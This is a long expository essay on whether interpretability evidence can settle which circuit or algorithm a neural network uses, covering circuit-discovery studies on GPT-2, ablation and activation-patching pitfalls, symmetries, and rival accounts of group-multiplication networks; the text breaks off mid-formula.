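Nobody can check every explanation of a language model, and the usual methods return only one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is because they rest on the unstated assumption that a single mechanism performs each task.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

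This search gave Chen and colleagues two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each always preferred the right name when run alone, with every other connection set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, the resulting circuits had only 11 connections in common. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that large networks will contain very different circuits with nearly the same output. A circuit's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections, and there are so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum.

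When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The larger circuit can do the task alone, but the model failed even with 1,193 of that circuit's 1,289 connections and thousands of others still in place. Running a circuit alone is therefore a rather weak test of what the whole model does, and two circuits passing it doesn't show that the model has two complete mechanisms for the task.

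A stricter test also makes the circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the test required only the right name, and by 34% when it required them to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Researchers can also get different circuits without trying to. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on the same model and task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The most common result (41%) was a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, followed by a small circuit concentrated in the late layers (28%).

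Many of these circuits were poor explanations, so they didn't all fit the evidence equally well. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Still, when Mahale compared only which layers circuits of equal size were in, 27% of pairs differed. Some different-looking circuits may also carry out the same computation, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests, but Mahale's circuits tended to be right about different sentences.

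The choice of unit matters too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions, using two sizes of unit. The larger were *attention heads*, which move information between words, and *MLP blocks*, which process each word's activations separately. The smaller were the neurons inside the MLP blocks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half the examples.

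With the larger units, the task's circuit made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 3.9% with neurons. For example, most of the neurons that mattered for one addition problem did not matter for most others.

But the circuits made of larger units were barely specific to any task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. So the circuits in these experiments either recurred across examples or were specific to a task, but not both. Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

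They also compared two search methods. With the larger units, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average. One method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method could alter the circuit more than changing the task.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Some claims are about a particular group of neurons rather than a whole task. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar", which was correct, to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

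The first experiment used multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city, even though the zeroing result alone suggested that the neurons stored facts about capitals.

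The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied in the neurons' values from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, this made the models prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying in the values of random neurons never had this effect.

Changing the answer usually did not require the full group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

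The models didn't necessarily have two separate mechanisms, since adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of whole subsets fairly well. Similarly, if a balance tips at 4 kg and you have twelve weights of about 1 kg each, several separate sets of four can tip it through the same mechanism.

Separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is only suggestive. The counts also leave out any alternatives among the thousands of neurons outside each group.

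### When a useful explanation is enough

An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that it only has to predict what a network will do and let people control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. On this view, no single explanation is correct for every purpose, and researchers have different purposes. Once they have fixed their questions and the kinds of explanation they will accept, which explanations do best is an objective matter. A tie is harmless if any of the tied explanations would serve the researchers' purpose.

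This seems right for the XOR network. Someone who needs to predict its answers, or what will happen if h₃ breaks, can use either reading without error, so knowing which one is true wouldn't help them.

The reply that competing explanations have all been useful so far is weaker when people use an explanation outside the conditions in which they tested it. Suppose the tests don't settle whether a state in a language model tracks truth or common opinion. Someone who relies on that state to detect falsehoods needs to know which it tracks, because truth and common opinion differ when most people are mistaken.

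Being able to change a model's behavior can also mislead researchers about how well they understand it. Someone could zero Yavuz's neurons for capital cities and make the model less sure of its answers without learning how it knows any capital. In the two-step questions, the selected neurons worked well on rephrasings of the same question but had much smaller effects on other questions.

Sometimes people need the explanation itself. Mahale's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. If one competent auditor attributes a decision to the early layers and another attributes it to the late layers, the regulator can't treat both reports as correct just because each circuit was useful to someone.

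Even an explanation's usefulness has to be judged against a proper comparison. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent in interpretability is a method that finds an explanation in an untrained network. The paper gives an example in which a probe predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, using the activations of a language model with random weights. A researcher who reported that accuracy for a trained model, without testing an untrained one, might credit training with information that the activations already carried before it.

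Someone can accept all this and still believe that each network runs one true algorithm. But no one can claim to have found that algorithm until the evidence rules out the other candidates.

### Asserting what all the survivors imply

Economists often have data that don't determine the number they want to estimate, and many no longer treat this as a failure. In *partial identification*, researchers find the *identified set*, which contains all the values consistent with the data and their assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts this with choosing one hypothesis from several that the evidence can't distinguish, and recommends weaker, more credible assumptions.

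In the cat example, you and the cat weigh 75 kg together. If you know that you weigh between 69 and 71 kg, the cat must weigh between 4 and 6 kg. That range is enough to tell you that a medicine safe for cats over 3 kg is safe for this one. You could assume that you weigh exactly 70 kg and conclude that the cat weighs 5 kg, but the extra precision would come from the assumption, not the scale.

The same reasoning applies to readings. All three readings of the XOR network imply that h₃ stops the network from answering True when both inputs are true, and that setting h₃ to zero in that case will make it answer True. A researcher can assert both claims without choosing a reading, but can't assert that the last step is an OR gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations instead of one arbitrary member.

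In a language model, it is hard to know whether researchers have found every circuit that passes the tests, and what the known circuits have in common may not hold for the rest. Chen and colleagues found a sample of 20 circuits, which all shared 11 connections. Just three of these connections, run alone, gave the right name 86.7% of the time, and without those three, the search couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task. But when the researchers split the task into two parts according to the order of the names, they found good circuits for each part that used none of the three. Removing any one of the three from the full model also left accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

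Researchers can reduce the number of explanations that pass by running more tests on the network or by permitting fewer kinds of explanation. More tests help most when several pathways in a network could each produce the behaviour alone, since an intervention may distinguish between them. Permitting only simple explanations also helps, but it may leave more than one, because two explanations can be equally simple. In a symmetrical network, they can be mirror images of each other.

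The interventions rely on assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state their assumptions, and lists several behind activation patching. One is that swapping activations doesn't trigger a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. A researcher who doesn't assume this can't rule out some explanations that the swap would otherwise eliminate.

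## What unlimited probing of a network can and cannot settle

Duhem and Quine had in mind sciences whose objects are hard to manipulate and measure. Astronomers could not move Uranus to see how its neighbours would respond, and Foucault had to trust his apparatus. Neural networks are much easier to manipulate and measure, so the philosophers' arguments may not apply to them at all.

### The argument from complete access

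Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's weights and architecture and can observe it exactly, reproduce any experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point with any precision. A physicist in the same position could see every subatomic particle and move any atom at will.

Each advantage removes a familiar source of doubt. Researchers who know all the weights don't have to guess at a missing piece of the mechanism, as astronomers did with Neptune and Vulcan. If they can record every activation exactly, they can't blame a failed prediction on a faulty instrument. They can also rerun any prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same, which economists can't do with the interest rate in a recession.

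The argument's last premise is that if two readings predict different results for some run or intervention, a researcher can perform it. The result will show that at least one reading is wrong, so no two readings that differ in any prediction need stay undecided. On this view, the thousands of circuits that pass the usual tests show only that the tests were weak. Underdetermination in a network would come from missing evidence that anyone could go and find, like the shopper's receipt.

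Neuroscientists have much less control over what they study than neural network researchers do. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* discusses the search for engrams, the physical traces of memories. The candidates include molecules, the synapses that connect neurons, and groups of neurons. To choose between them, a neuroscientist would like to change one candidate and hold the others fixed, but interventions in the brain change several things at once. In a network, a researcher can overwrite one activation and freeze all the others at their normal values, so that none of them change in response.

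### Two pathways with the same signal

The argument works well in a small case. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, two hidden units A and B, and an output Y. Both hidden units copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

It resembles a lamp with two switches, either of which can turn it on, and a mechanism that always flips both together.

Suppose a researcher records the activations without yet knowing how the output depends on them. A, B and the output are all 0 when X is 0 and all 1 when X is 1. Three circuits fit these observations: one that uses only A, one that uses only B, and one that uses both. Each also gives the right output when run alone, which is the usual test of a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses two such pathways to explain why sound methods can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

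Researchers often prefer a circuit with no superfluous parts. Here, that preference rules out the circuit with both units, because either unit would be enough, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But the circuit with both units is the only correct description of the network.

Interventions on single units break the tie. The table gives the output that each circuit predicts and the output that the network produces.

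| Input | Intervention | Only A | Only B | A or B | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The top two rows are enough to eliminate the other circuits, and the bottom two show that each unit can produce the output by itself. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. A researcher who saw only the top two rows might wrongly infer that neither unit matters, because turning off either one changes nothing.

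Someone who could read the formula Y = A or B wouldn't need any of these experiments. But nobody can understand a formula with billions of weights by reading it, so for large networks the argument from complete access depends on researchers being able to run the decisive experiments.

### More runs than anyone can perform

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 50,000 possible tokens in each of 100 positions has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer that had performed a billion billion runs per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. Interventions multiply the number of possible runs. For example, one layer of GPT-2 Small, the language model from the previous section, has 3,072 neurons, so someone could ablate about 10⁹²⁵ different subsets of them.

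Telling two particular readings apart usually takes far fewer runs, because one input on which they disagree is enough. If they disagree on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including such an input. If they disagree on one in a trillion, the same chance requires a sample of about three trillion. A researcher who has stated both readings precisely may be able to work out where they disagree and test them there, as in the table above. But a rare disagreement may be the important one. Two readings of how a model refuses harmful requests could differ only on prompts that contain a certain odd phrase, and someone might be looking for that phrase.

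### Questions that are hard to compute

Someone might try to compute the answer from the weights instead of running the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many of the questions they study are *NP-hard*, even for simple layered networks. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can answer every case of an NP-hard question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

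One such question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output on a single input. Another is whether ablating some small set of neurons would change that output. Accepting a circuit that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest doesn't make the first question easier. Deciding whether a small circuit matches the network on every input, as a reading of the whole network would require, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be even harder.

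Some related tasks take little time, such as finding a circuit that gives the right output and identifying one neuron that it can't do without. One way is to remove neurons in turn until the output changes, and then put the last one back. In the network with two pathways, with X = 1, removing A leaves the output at 1, and then removing B changes it to 0. Putting B back leaves the circuit that uses only B. If the researcher removes B first, the same procedure leaves the circuit that uses only A. Both answers are correct, and the order of removal determines which one the researcher gets. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method also removes one component at a time. They think this helps explain why such methods find useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

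It is also feasible to test whether a behaviour survives no matter which combination of neurons is removed from a chosen group, provided the group is small. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons were small enough, with 4,096 subsets each, but a group of 100 has about 10³⁰.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to analyse than the hardest networks of the same size, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also prove that several of the single-input questions can be translated into a standard logic problem that programs often solve well in practice. The weights determine whether the small circuit exists, even when the answer is hard to compute. But if nobody can find the run that would separate two readings, the choice between them may stay undecided indefinitely.

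### States that the network never enters

In normal runs of the two-pathway network, A and B are always equal. Every intervention in the table made them differ, so the experiments distinguished the three circuits by putting the network into states it never enters on its own. If researchers refused to count those states as evidence, all three circuits would fit again. Counting them requires assuming that the network's behaviour in artificial states reveals how it works in normal ones.

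Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this assumption can mislead researchers. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The unit h₁ is *disconnected*, because changing it never affects the output. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning it is 0 on every normal run but would affect the output if someone changed it. The remaining unit, h₃, carries the number.

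Suppose the base input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, so they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose a researcher instead swaps along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. Their average is 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run, so the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

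So this swap has the same effect as copying h₃, although h₁ can't affect the output and h₂ never varies. The two runs differ in h₁, and the swap turns that difference into a change in h₂. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries the number. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in the model's middle layers pass on the position of the repeated name, and that a nearby MLP block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched this block with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A score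 of 100% would mean that, on average, the model no longer favored either name.

| What they swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference (measured in log-odds) reduces it to about 6.5 to 1. Yet swapping the whole block, which contains the direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. As in the toy network, most of the direction's effect also depended on a disconnected part, which has no effect alone. Makelov and colleagues contrast this with a direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. That direction removed 140.7% of the preference, and 127.5% without its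 disconnected part. They regard it as a genuine representation of the name's position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that if swapping along a direction changes the output, that is a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover. They also doubted that there was much to explain in GPT-2, because the swap in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while they had found directions in another model with scores of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the shift in the model's preference because several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can shift half the preference without changing the answer.

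Wu and colleagues also object that h₃, the obviously correct unit in the toy network, would fail a test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

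But that calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, and the formula for swapping along a direction requires a length of one. With the length corrected, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The mixed direction now passes too, so the test still can't distinguish between them. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part of either h₃ or the mixed direction leaves that direction. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions.

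Both groups accept that the toy network has another description. Instead of h₁ and h₂, someone could describe it with their sum and their difference. The sum then contributes x to the output, the difference contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x, which makes

y = x − x + x.

On this description, the mixed direction is one of two working routes for the number, and a third route cancels one of them. The original description has one route, plus a disconnected unit and a dormant unit. No experiment on the toy network could favour either description, because both describe the same arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, but they don't think it is artificial in GPT-2, where a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components. They also find it implausible that MLP blocks throughout the model contain pairs of routes that happen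 to cancel. They may be right, but they base this on plausibility rather than on the result of a swap.

Interventions often produce artificial states, meaning states outside the network's normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical reason. Suppose the normal states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Combining coordinates in this way can produce points outside nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units' axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods on language models, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, and all three produced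 states that differed measurably from normal ones.

Grant and colleagues argue that some of these departures are harmless, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. Copying h₃ in the toy network gave (1, 0, 5), which also never occurs in normal runs, where h₁ and h₃ are always equal, but the mismatch is in h₁, which has no effect. Setting h₂ to 2 is more serious because it activates a pathway that is otherwise silent. They propose penalising swaps that move far from normal states, and in one language model this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. The penalty can't help with the two-pathway network, though, because its normal states don't distinguish the three circuits.

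The way researchers search for a direction can also inflate its effect. Directions found by distributed alignment search often change a model's output more than copying the entire state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP block, the learned direction scored 46.7% and the whole block scored −8%, so the rest would score about −55%.

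In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small language model read a film review, and swapping one learned direction moved its answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. The direction had been trained with an objective that rewarded ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A large effect may therefore reflect the researcher's training objective as much as the network, although a direction with an inflated effect may still play some role.

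### What counts as removing a component

Ablation requires another auxiliary assumption, because a researcher who "removes" a component has to put some value in its place. Adolfi and colleagues note that those who object to using zero often use the component's average value or its value on another input instead.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. Suppose the two-pathway network computes "A or B" by adding the two units and outputting 1 if the total is above 0.4. Setting A to zero never changes the output, because B alone gives the right answer. But A's average over the two inputs is 0.5. If the researcher uses that value when X is 0, the total is 0.5 and the output changes from 0 to 1. So A appears necessary when it is replaced with its average, but not when it is set to zero. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities showed the opposite pattern, seeming to matter only when set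 to zero.

This is Duhem's problem applied to neural networks. The hypothesis that the network doesn't need A predicts the result of an ablation only if we also assume that the replacement value fairly represents A's absence. If the output changes, either the hypothesis or that assumption may be wrong.

Complete access makes the problem smaller. Duhem's physicists couldn't easily check every assumption about their apparatus, but a researcher can try zero, the average and a thousand other values in an afternoon. An interpretation that specifies the formula, such as "the output is 1 if A + B is above 0.4", predicts all of these results without assuming which value represents absence. The vaguer claim that the network "needs" A requires that assumption, and further runs can't determine which value to choose.

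### A microprocessor open to every experiment

Even with complete access to a system and ample data, researchers may fail to interpret it correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and a simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Engineers already understood the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against how it actually worked.

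Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Transistors whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading because they have no special connection to the game.

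Other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they weren't directly involved in setting it. A statistical analysis of how regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording conclude that their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding.

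The experiment was limited. The chip only started up the three games, and Jonas and Kording did not write small programs that would make it repeat a single operation. They say that isolating a function like this could have made the removals more informative. They also say that if someone had a way of coming up with the right structure, it would be fairly easy to test. For example, a person who suspects that a group of transistors adds two numbers can feed it numbers and check whether it outputs their sum.

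The engineers' account of the microprocessor fits all the evidence, and a few more experiments would rule out the "Donkey Kong transistor", so this is not a case of rival theories that all fit. The difficulty was thinking of the right account, which is closer to Stanford's worry about alternatives that nobody has conceived. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) describe a similar difficulty in brain research in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They recount that many scientists expected detailed maps of the brain's wiring to lead to explanations of thought, but the maps fell short. One reason they give is that a neural circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental function. Another is that nobody can search such a map without assumptions about what to look for.

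### Readings that agree on every run

Complete access remedies transient underdetermination. If two readings disagree about any run or intervention, the evidence that would decide between them is available, even if finding it takes a good idea or more computing power than anyone has. But if they agree about every possible run and intervention, no such evidence exists. A researcher could give the toy network every number as input and set its units to every combination of values without finding a result that favours "one route" over "two routes and a third that cancels one of them".

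With unlimited time, a researcher who had a network's files could compile Quine's complete list of observable events for that network and add the unperformed experiments that Putnam wanted to include. Quine had already granted all this evidence in his stronger thesis, so complete access can't refute the thesis. It doesn't support the thesis either, because someone still has to find incompatible readings that fit everything on the list.

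A network leaves room for such readings even though every weight and activation is open to view, unlike the molecules and electrons in Quine's examples, which nobody observes directly. A reading adds a claim that the recorded values don't contain, such as that h₁ stores the first input or that two routes cancel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the features in interpretability to subatomic particles, because researchers have to propose them to explain what they see. Some readings also depend on facts outside the network, such as whether its input comes from a car door or a thermometer, which probing the network cannot reveal.

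With access to a network's formula, people can sometimes prove that two readings of the network agree on every possible run without performing any. Physicists can rarely do this. For the toy network, the proof is that x − x + x = x. When a proof is that short, Norton would suspect that the two readings are one account written in two ways.

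## When two readings are rivals and when they are the same account

Two different readings of a network are rivals only if they can't both be true of it. In the network with two pathways, the claim that the output depends only on A contradicts the claim that either A or B is enough, and setting A to zero shows which claim is wrong.

Other differences are less serious. One reading may give more detail, as when one researcher says that a network sorts a list and another says that it sorts the list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. Both can be right, and the second implies the first. A reading may also be incomplete, leaving out something the network needs to produce its behaviour. For example, it is correct to say that one unit of the XOR network detects when both inputs are true, but this doesn't explain what that unit does to the output. Or two readings may be the same account with different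 labels, like Quine's theories with "electron" and "molecule" swapped.

### Relabelled and rotated networks

The XOR network answers True if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5 is above zero, where h₃ is the unit that detects when both inputs are true. If h₁ and h₃ are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the formula becomes −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 0.5 and h₁ becomes the detector, but every output stays the same. Researchers studying the two versions would name different units in their reports, but exchanging the labels "h₁" and "h₃" turns either report into the other, including its predictions about interventions.

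The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Small can be ordered in about 10⁹³⁸¹ ways, and all the resulting versions of the model compute the same thing.

Units can also change scale. Many networks use a nonlinear step called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If someone doubles everything that feeds into such a unit and halves the weights on its output, its activations double but the network's output stays the same.

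Rotation works in a similar way. The output of the rotated AND network is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. Rotating both the state (h₁, h₂) and the output weights (1, 1) back by 20 degrees gives a network whose hidden units are simply x₁ and x₂ and whose output is

1.28x₁ + 0.60x₂ − 1.8.

Both networks output 0.08 for the input (1, 1), and they agree on every other input because a weighted sum doesn't change when the activations and weights rotate together. One network stores the first input along the h₁ axis and the other stores it 20 degrees away, but this difference is only a choice of axes.

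This wouldn't work if the next step treated each unit separately, as ReLU does. ReLU turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. So a rotation that only relabels one network can change what another computes. Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the general rule for circuits in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Changing the coordinates of a variable, and adjusting the functions around it to match, gives a new circuit that is just as faithful to the model.

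If two readings differ only in their labels, the variables of each can be translated into those of the other. This isn't possible for the OR and AND readings of the XOR network. Only the AND reading's variables distinguish no true inputs from two, and only the OR reading's variables show which input is true when just one is. But h₁, h₂ and h₃ together determine the variables of both readings, so the readings are two summaries of one computation. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the network's only algorithm.

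### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers took several papers to resolve a dispute over networks trained to combine the elements of a *group*. A finite group is a finite set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and how you bracket a string of combinations must not affect the result. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, with 8 + 6 = 2. The ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S5. It has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements, and combining two of them means doing one shuffle after the other. The order can affect the result. With four cards, swapping the first and third and then reversing the row turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 1 2 3, but reversing the row first gives 2 3 4 1.

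The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer with ReLU activations. They take two elements of a group as input and are trained to output their product. The group S5 has 120 elements, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and researchers can check them all.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, interpret these networks as multiplying matrices. In group theory, a *representation* assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. (Interpretability uses the word in a different sense.) On a clock, the hour h can be a rotation by 30h degrees. To compute 8 + 6, a network would combine rotations of 240 and 180 degrees, which equals a rotation of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. It would then test each possible answer by undoing that answer's rotation and adding up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix.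 If a rotation of θ remains, this sum is 2 cos θ. It is 2 for the right answer, since no rotation remains, 1.73 for 1 or 3 o'clock, and −2 for 8 o'clock. Shuffles need larger matrices, but the steps are the same.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from a network trained on S5. The sums predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for the possible answers. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of entries from those representations' matrices. The researchers could also extract the multiplied matrices from the hidden layer. Removing the parts they considered essential destroyed the network's performance, while removing the parts they considered noise did no harm.

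Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses *subgroups*, which are smaller groups inside S5. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup. The other 96 shuffles fall into four sets of 24, according to where they send that card. These five sets are the subgroup's *cosets*. In the trained networks, a given neuron received nearly the same contribution from every shuffle in the same coset of some subgroup.

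Consider a neuron that helps determine whether two shuffles together move a card from fifth place to first. After the first shuffle, the card can be in any of five places. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Place between the shuffles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle fills first place from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

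If the two places match, the card ends up first and the numbers cancel. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second fills first place from place 1, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2. The neuron fires, so the card did not end up first. If the second shuffle fills first place from place 4 instead, the sum is −4 and ReLU makes it zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of starting and final places, and together they identify the shuffle.

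Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions. Reversing the signs of both numbers shouldn't matter, since they still cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they did this, but reversing only one sign reduced accuracy to 0%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron fire for negative sums too. The networks' errors, already tiny, became smaller.

They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication account fitted the coset account equally well. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except with the simplest matrices, which record only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. They also pointed out that S5 has 156 subgroups but far fewer basic representations, so the two accounts could not be the same account in different terms.

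Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. (This is not the Wu who defended distributed alignment search with other colleagues.) Four arrows in three dimensions can point from a centre to the corners of a tetrahedron, with the same angle between every pair, and five arrows can be equally spaced in this way in four dimensions. The matrices of one representation of S5 rearrange these five arrows exactly as the shuffles rearrange five cards. The networks had learned such arrows, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows.

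This leads to a method that doesn't require multiplying any matrices. Each arrow has a number nᵢ, which depends on its direction. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the shuffle that does nothing exactly when z is the right answer. The network never computes g, but when Wu and colleagues' formula is worked out for the five arrows, the neurons' contributions add up, apart from a scaling factor, to

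score = S/4 − (5/4) × Σ max(0, n₉₍ᵢ₎ − nᵢ),

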